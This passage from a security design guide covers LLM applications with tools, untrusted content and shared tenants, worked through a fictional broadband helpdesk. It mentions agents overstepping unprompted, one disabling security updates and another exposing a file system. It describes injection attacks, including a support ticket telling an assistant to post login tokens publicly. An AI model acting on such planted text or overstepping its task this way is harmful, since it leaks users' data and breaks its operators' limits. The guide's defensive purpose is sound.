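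The division won't always be this clear. If an assistant's tools use a credential that works for every tenant, one injected instruction could expose all of them. None of the five injection attacks did this, partly because Atlassian's assistant used the victim's permissions. That control worked when the others failed, but such controls tend to get little attention in attack reports.

The uncapped outbound request was the most common weakness in the table's five cases, but that may be partly because researchers know it well and look for it first. An attack that quietly changes a record, like the one Bargury demonstrated, requires more knowledge of how a particular company works and may be harder to show on a test account.

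### What a list of flaws leaves out

Developers can't use case reports to estimate what share of products have a flaw, because few people publish failed attacks. If researchers broke six products, the public might see the same six reports whether they had tested six or 600. The reports also aren't evidence that Atlassian and Salesforce are less careful than their competitors. Both sell widely used products with access to valuable data, which makes those products attractive for researchers to test.

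Most reports don't give the number of attempts either. PromptArmor's report on Copilot Cowork is an exception, with five successes in five trials. A screenshot of one successful theft could come from an attack that works every time or one that worked once in fifty attempts, and it doesn't show how a newer model would respond. The experiments on injection measure how often attacks succeed much better, but they use invented offices and banks.

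A demonstration doesn't show that anyone has used a flaw to steal data. The Hacker News notes that neither Rovo report contains evidence of an attack on a real organisation, and that this doesn't prove there was none. 三村 likewise found no confirmed abuse of SalesBleed in public documents. Victims might not notice an attack. Rovo's chat looked normal after PromptArmor's attack, and Varonis warns that ResearchAgent's activity resembles ordinary research. The lack of known victims is some reassurance, but less than it would be if attacks left obvious signs. The ChatGPT and Asana cases did involve real customers' data, though nobody set out to steal it.

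Many of those who report these flaws also sell protection, including PromptArmor, Varonis, Zenity and Noma. Joseph and colleagues mention the Muse incident while introducing a Salesforce security product. This gives them a reason to use dramatic names and severe language, as when Varonis calls Rovo's research tool "a turnkey leakage engine". It makes sense to doubt their wording more than their description of how a flaw works, because the affected product's vendor could easily refute a false description.

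RovoBlast has the strongest outside support of the Rovo reports, since Atlassian fixed the flaw and the Bugcrowd record marks it as resolved. Only PromptArmor has reported that the file attack works with web search switched off. The cross-tenant claim that OffSeq summarised has less support than either.

Vendors have the opposite incentive, and they also decide what counts as a flaw. Willison mentions that a researcher told Google that Antigravity could leak data through images, and that Google classified this as intended behaviour. Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue, so further reports could not earn a bounty. A count of paid bounties or officially numbered flaws would miss such cases. Neither Rovo flaw had an entry in the main US vulnerability databases when The Hacker News checked.

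A single case can still disprove a general assurance. Once one attack has worked with web search switched off, an administrator can no longer rely on that switch, however rare such attacks may be. The software firm can also try the reported attacks on its own system. For example, it could put a harmless instruction in its public contact form, ask the assistant to summarise the message, and watch for any outgoing request.

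## Designing an application from the three answers

Testing reported attacks finds flaws in a system that already exists. A designer can ask the three questions earlier, while the application is still being planned and a tool or shared store can be removed without rework.

### From answers to requirements

The procedure has six steps:

1. List all the text that can reach the context, every call the code will run for the model, and every store that several customers' sessions use.
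2. Answer the three questions from those lists, because product descriptions leave things out.
3. Write the worst case as one sentence that names who could cause it and what it would cost.
4. Put a control against it in ordinary code.
5. Write a test that fails if the control is missing.
6. Decide whether the company can live with the loss that remains.

NCSC advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM at all.

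To test a control in code, it is better to replace the model with a short script that follows every instruction. Testing through the chat window can mislead, because a good model may refuse a planted instruction 999 times in 1,000, and the test would nearly always pass even if the developer forgot to write the control. NCSC describes the worst case of an injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, and the script gives the tester that access.

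| Tools | Untrusted content | Several tenants | Worst case | Main requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Someone relies on a false answer | Plain-text display and no secrets in the context | Ask the model for an image link. The browser must request nothing |
| Yes | No | No | A user or a model error triggers the most harmful call | Limits in the tools' code and credentials | A script sends each tool its worst arguments. The code must reject them |
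| No | Yes | No | A stranger decides what the user reads | A narrow set of values that a document can pass on | Hide a false phone number in a document. It must not reach the user |
| No | No | Yes | One tenant reads another's data | A permission filter before the code assembles the context | Store a nonsense phrase for one tenant. Another must not find it by any route |
| Yes | Yes | No | A stranger acts with the user's permissions | Permissions that fall when outside text arrives | Plant an instruction and let a script obey it. The call must fail |
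| Yes | No | Yes | A tool reads or changes another tenant's records | Credentials limited to the current tenant | Call every tool with another tenant's record IDs. Each call must fail |
| No | Yes | Yes | One tenant's customer misleads another tenant's users | An owner on every stored item, including summaries | Plant text in one tenant and ask about it in another. It must not enter the context |
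| Yes | Yes | Yes | A stranger's text sets off actions across many tenants | All of the above, checked at every call | Plant text that names another tenant's account and let a script obey it. The account must not change |

An application also needs the requirements from every row whose "yes" answers all apply to it. For example, a single-tenant agent that reads email needs limits on its tools and on what a document can pass on, as well as falling permissions.

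### How the answers combine

A stranger can use untrusted content to spoil a model's answer, and can also act through the model if it has tools. *Agentic AI and Security* describes such an attack on a company that automatically copied public support tickets from Zendesk, a helpdesk product, into Jira, its internal tracker. The attacker submitted a ticket telling the model to find long strings beginning with "eyj", as login tokens do, and put them in a public comment. An employee's assistant read the ticket while the employee was only browsing Jira.

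Developers can easily miss that data shared between tenants can be a source of untrusted content. If tenants share a store of past conversations, each tenant's users can write text that other tenants' sessions will read. The answer to the untrusted content question is then "yes", even if the application reads no websites or email.

Planted text also spreads further when more companies share a store. Suppose a planted note matches one question in 500, and sixty companies each receive 500 questions a day. The note enters sixty sessions a day if the companies share one store, but only one if each company has its own.

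If the application also has tools, an attack can cross from one customer to another. Someone who deals with one company plants a note containing an instruction in the shared store, a session at a second company retrieves it, and the model follows it by calling a tool with a key that works for every customer. If the application writes the tool's result back to the store, later sessions can pick up the instruction from that result too.

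### A helpdesk page that answers questions

Suppose Elm, a broadband provider, builds a helpdesk assistant. The first release searches 300 help articles that Elm's staff wrote, and the model answers from the best matches. The code runs the same search for every question, so the model has no tools, and all three answers are "no".

The worst case is a false promise, such as telling a customer they can leave a contract early without a fee. Elm shows the answer as plain text. Beneath it, the page's own code adds links to the articles the search returned, so customers can check the answer. The assistant has no account data, so someone who asks why their bill went up gets a general answer that may not help much.

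To test this release, Elm's staff write fifty questions that the articles don't answer and count how often the assistant invents something. This test measures the model's behavior, so the result is a rate, and Elm has to decide what rate it can accept. The image test in the table is pass or fail.

### Reading customers' uploads

Customers then ask to send in screenshots, bills and photographs of their routers. Customers often didn't write the text in these files, so the answer on untrusted content changes to "yes".

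Suppose a customer finds a repair guide on a forum and uploads it to ask whether it suits their router. The guide contains hidden instructions for the model to recommend a "priority support" number that belongs to a fraudster. The customer has good reason to trust the number because it appears on Elm's own page.

Elm therefore has a separate model read the file and return only four values: a router model and an error code, both from Elm's lists, a date, and an amount in pounds. The main model never receives the file. The code rejects amounts above £1,000, partly because an eleven-digit phone number would otherwise fit in that field.

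This makes the assistant much less helpful with documents. It can identify an error code in a screenshot but can't explain a confusing letter, so customers who send one have to wait for a person. Elm could let the reader write a free-form summary instead, but then the summary could include the fraudster's number.

The test is to hide a made-up phone number in each type of file that Elm accepts, then search for that number in everything the main model received. Checking only the answer would miss cases where the model received the number but didn't use it.

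### Serving many companies

Elm now sells the assistant to 59 other providers, including a rival called Oak. The assistant also now saves a summary of each solved case, and later sessions can search these summaries for similar faults.

One new danger is that Oak's data could appear in an answer at Elm. A less obvious one is that a customer of Oak could describe an invented fault in the chat and claim that phoning the fraudster's number fixed it. The summary could then give that advice to customers of all sixty companies. The restricted reader doesn't prevent this, because it handles files and this text came through the chat box.

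Elm's server adds the company's ID from the login session to every search, saved summary and cache key. The company's staff must also approve each summary before it becomes searchable, because the ID alone wouldn't stop one customer of Oak from misleading another. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at every turn of a conversation, because text added in earlier turns stays in the conversation.

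The drawback is that companies can't learn from each other. If Oak's staff discover in March that an update breaks a common router, Elm's assistant may still lack that information in April. Elm could employ someone to write general articles about such faults for everybody, leaving out the customers' details.

A tester saves a case containing a nonsense phrase at Oak, logs in at Elm, and looks for the phrase through the chat, the search page, the staff dashboard and the export function, and by fetching the case by its ID. The test fails if the phrase turns up anywhere. The tester should also send a search with no company ID, which has to produce an error.

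### Issuing account credits

Finally, the companies want the assistant to compensate customers for outages, and all three answers are now "yes".

A careless version of the tool would be `credit(company, account, amount)`, with one key for all sixty companies. If each company has 20,000 customers and the only limit is £20 per account, the worst case is £24 million in false credits. Text planted at one company could trigger credits at another.

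Elm instead builds claim_outage_credit(), which takes no arguments. The code gets the customer and company from the session and finds the outage in that company's records. It then multiplies the days without service by the daily price and pays the result, up to £20 per customer per month. Each company has its own key and a limit of fifty automatic credits a day.

Strictly, the tool should also stop working once a stranger's text has entered the context. Elm can reasonably relax that rule because a planted instruction could only claim money the customer was already owed. The daily limit mostly protects against faulty outage records, which could otherwise trigger mistaken payments to a whole town. Goodwill credits depend on judgement, so a staff member approves each one after seeing the customer, the amount and the reason.

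These limits will annoy people. If a storm cuts off 3,000 customers, the first fifty claims use up the day's automatic credits, and someone has to raise the limit. Customers whose fault isn't in the records also have to wait, and they are probably the most likely to have uploaded a photograph as proof.

A test script in a session at Elm tries to credit an account at Oak, submits a claim for an outage that never happened, and submits two claims for a real one. It sends those two claims at the same time, because both could pass the check before either payment is recorded. It also sends fifty-one valid claims from different test accounts. The tester then reads the account ledgers, because the chat might report a refusal even though the payment went through.

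### When the answer is unclear

Suppose Elm wants to let the model search the web. This tool can send data out even though it is read-only, because the search company receives every query, and opening a result sends a request to whoever runs that site. The same is true of any tool whose requests can be seen by someone outside the company. The results also bring in text written by strangers, so this one tool can change two answers to "yes". If the tool searches only Elm's own articles, nobody outside sees the request, and the worst case is limited to what those articles contain.

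A developer can make web access safer without removing it. In *Agents Rule of Two*, Meta describes a travel assistant that may open only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composes itself. This closes the widest channel for leaking data, although Paul's attack on Claude's web_fetch tool shows that the choice among links can also leak information.

An internal wiki is harder to classify because the people who can edit it are employees. Suppose 3,000 of them can, and each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compromised in a given year. If compromises are independent, there is a 95% chance of at least one that year. The wiki may also import text from public tickets, as Jira did in the Zendesk attack. It should therefore count as untrusted content for an assistant that can pay people or delete things. For an assistant that only answers questions about annual leave,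 treating the wiki as trusted is defensible, because the damage would be small and the edit history would show which account made the change.

Meta's example of an internal coding agent suggests a compromise. In that example, a filter checks the author of everything the agent reads. Similarly, an assistant could use only wiki pages that a named group had written or approved, though new pages would then take longer to reach it.

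Departments of one company count as separate tenants if the company would treat mixing their data as a serious breach. Payroll is a tenant by this test if the warehouse team must not see its figures, while two sales teams that already read each other's reports probably aren't separate tenants. Arceo and Narsing count business units as tenants if the units need strict isolation. Departments have more legitimate exceptions to isolation than competing companies do, such as an auditor who reads everything, so permissions on individual documents often suit them better than separate stores.

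When an answer is in doubt, writing down the reason for a "no" and what would change it is more useful than defaulting to "yes". Defaulting to "yes" would put nearly every application in the last row of the table, and developers would start to ignore requirements that made no sense for a small tool.

### Comparison with the OWASP lists

OWASP now publishes two lists of risks. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition of one of them, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, as the product of hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter.

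The other list covers agentic applications and was released by OWASP (2025) in December 2025. Invicti explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools, memory and effects on other systems. Elm would need the agentic list by the time it adds credits, and arguably as soon as the assistant starts saving case summaries.

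The entries correspond to the three questions roughly like this:

| Question | LLM list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Excessive Agency; Improper Output Handling | Tool Misuse; Identity and Privilege Abuse; Unexpected Code Execution |
| Untrusted content | Prompt Injection; part of Data and Model Poisoning | Agent Goal Hijack; Memory and Context Poisoning; Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
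| Several tenants | Part of Sensitive Information Disclosure; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | No separate entry |
| None of them | Supply Chain; Unbounded Consumption; Misinformation; Hidden Context Exposure | Supply Chain; Human-Agent Trust Exploitation; Cascading Failures; Rogue Agents |

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* places retrieval leaks between tenants under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which ranks ninth. If Elm worked down the list in order, it would reach this problem almost last, even though sixty competing tenants share its system. The ranking reflects the whole industry, where many LLM applications have only one tenant. The lists are more useful to Elm as a check afterwards, because they include several risks that the three questions don't cover.

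Practitioners, for example, voted misinformation near the bottom despite its many incidents, according to Invicti. The first row of the table, a false answer with no attacker involved, therefore deserves more attention than security teams tend to give it.

Mend.io, which sells security software, proposes three other questions in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*: whether a component can call tools, whether it keeps state between sessions, and what it can write to and what depends on that. Asking what depends on the output would catch the shop's nightly refund job, which a developer could miss by answering "no" to the question about tools. But none of the three covers who wrote the text or whose data is on the system, so they would reveal little about why serving Oak changed Elm's risks.

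### Comparison with the NCSC's advice

For tools and untrusted content, the NCSC's December 2025 article on prompt injection leads to much the same controls. It recommends rules in code over filters on the input, and warns developers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. It doesn't discuss tenants, so a developer who followed only that advice could still put Oak's cases into Elm's answers.

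The article also recommends monitoring, which the three questions don't cover. An attacker will probably need several tries to find wording that works, so failed tool calls may be the earliest sign of an attack. If Elm's credit tool normally rejects ten claims a day and then rejects 200 from one account within an hour, someone should look at that account before the attacker finds a gap.

In May 2026 the agency co-wrote stricter guidance with its counterparts in Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. That guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading could rule out Elm's credits and perhaps the customers' bills. The three questions are more permissive because they allow a risky task once code has made its worst case small enough. That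 seems reasonable for a £20 credit, but it would be much harder to defend for a tool that can disconnect a phone line someone may need for an emergency call.

Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports interim advice from August, ahead of formal guidance, that organisations should begin by assessing how much autonomy a system needs. Handling outage credits needs hardly any. Elm's code already determines the customer, the amount and whether the claim is valid, so a button on the account page could do the same job without a model. The assistant is worth having only if many customers would rather describe their problem than look for the button.

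### What the three questions leave out

None of the three questions is specifically about private data. An assistant that summarises public planning notices could have the same three answers as one that summarises patients' letters. The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two both include private data explicitly. In the procedure above, it comes up only when someone writes the worst case, and a hurried team might write "a wrong summary" for both assistants. A simple remedy is to note the most damaging thing each source contains beside its entry on the list.

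**Compromised suppliers** can cause harm without planting text in any document. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imaginary company whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds another firm's scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and can use sensitive account functions because the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked earlier. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

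Elm's credit tool would limit the damage in such a case, because it checks every claim against the session and the outage records. Those checks wouldn't help if the scheduling component had its own key to the billing system. Goedecke compares connecting to an outside MCP server with importing a library that the developer can't inspect and that can change at any moment. Developers can't stay on a version they have reviewed, as they can with an ordinary library, so the server should have access only to what the company could accept losing.

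**A model that misbehaves unprompted** can do harm even when every source of text is trustworthy. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Goedecke imagines a coding agent that is asked to make some work notes available on all of a user's devices and puts the entire file system on a public server. Answering "yes" to the question about tools covers these cases, like that of PocketOS's deleted database, only if the designer limits every call the model can make, including those that no attacker would want.

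Mascellino reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. Elm could add a switch that turns off credits for all sixty companies, and should test the switch before it is needed.

**Denial of service** needs no special access either. Goedecke points out that models respond slowly and run on scarce hardware, so a fairly small number of simultaneous requests can tie up an application. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in OWASP's new list, and Invicti reports that counting requests is no longer enough. A hundred 200-token questions use 20,000 tokens, while a hundred 100,000-token uploads use ten million. Elm therefore needs token and spending limits for each user and each company, or one provider's customers could slow the service for the other 59.

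### When to ask again

Each of Elm's last three releases changed one answer. An answer can also change when nobody thinks of the change as a release, and this is easier to miss. For example, a designer may let the chat window show images, an editor may start copying forum posts into the help articles, or a supplier may add a function to a server that the assistant already uses.

Elm can catch some of these automatically by keeping the lists from the first step alongside its code. If a programmer adds a tool, a source of text or a credential that isn't on the lists, the build fails until someone answers the questions again. This check doesn't detect changes that suppliers or editors make elsewhere, so Elm also needs a review at fixed intervals. The NCSC advises organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy still matches the risk they are willing to take.

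Replacing the model doesn't change any of the three answers, and the tests that use an obedient script will give the same results. But Elm has to repeat the fifty unanswerable questions, because a model that follows instructions better may still be more likely to make up an answer.
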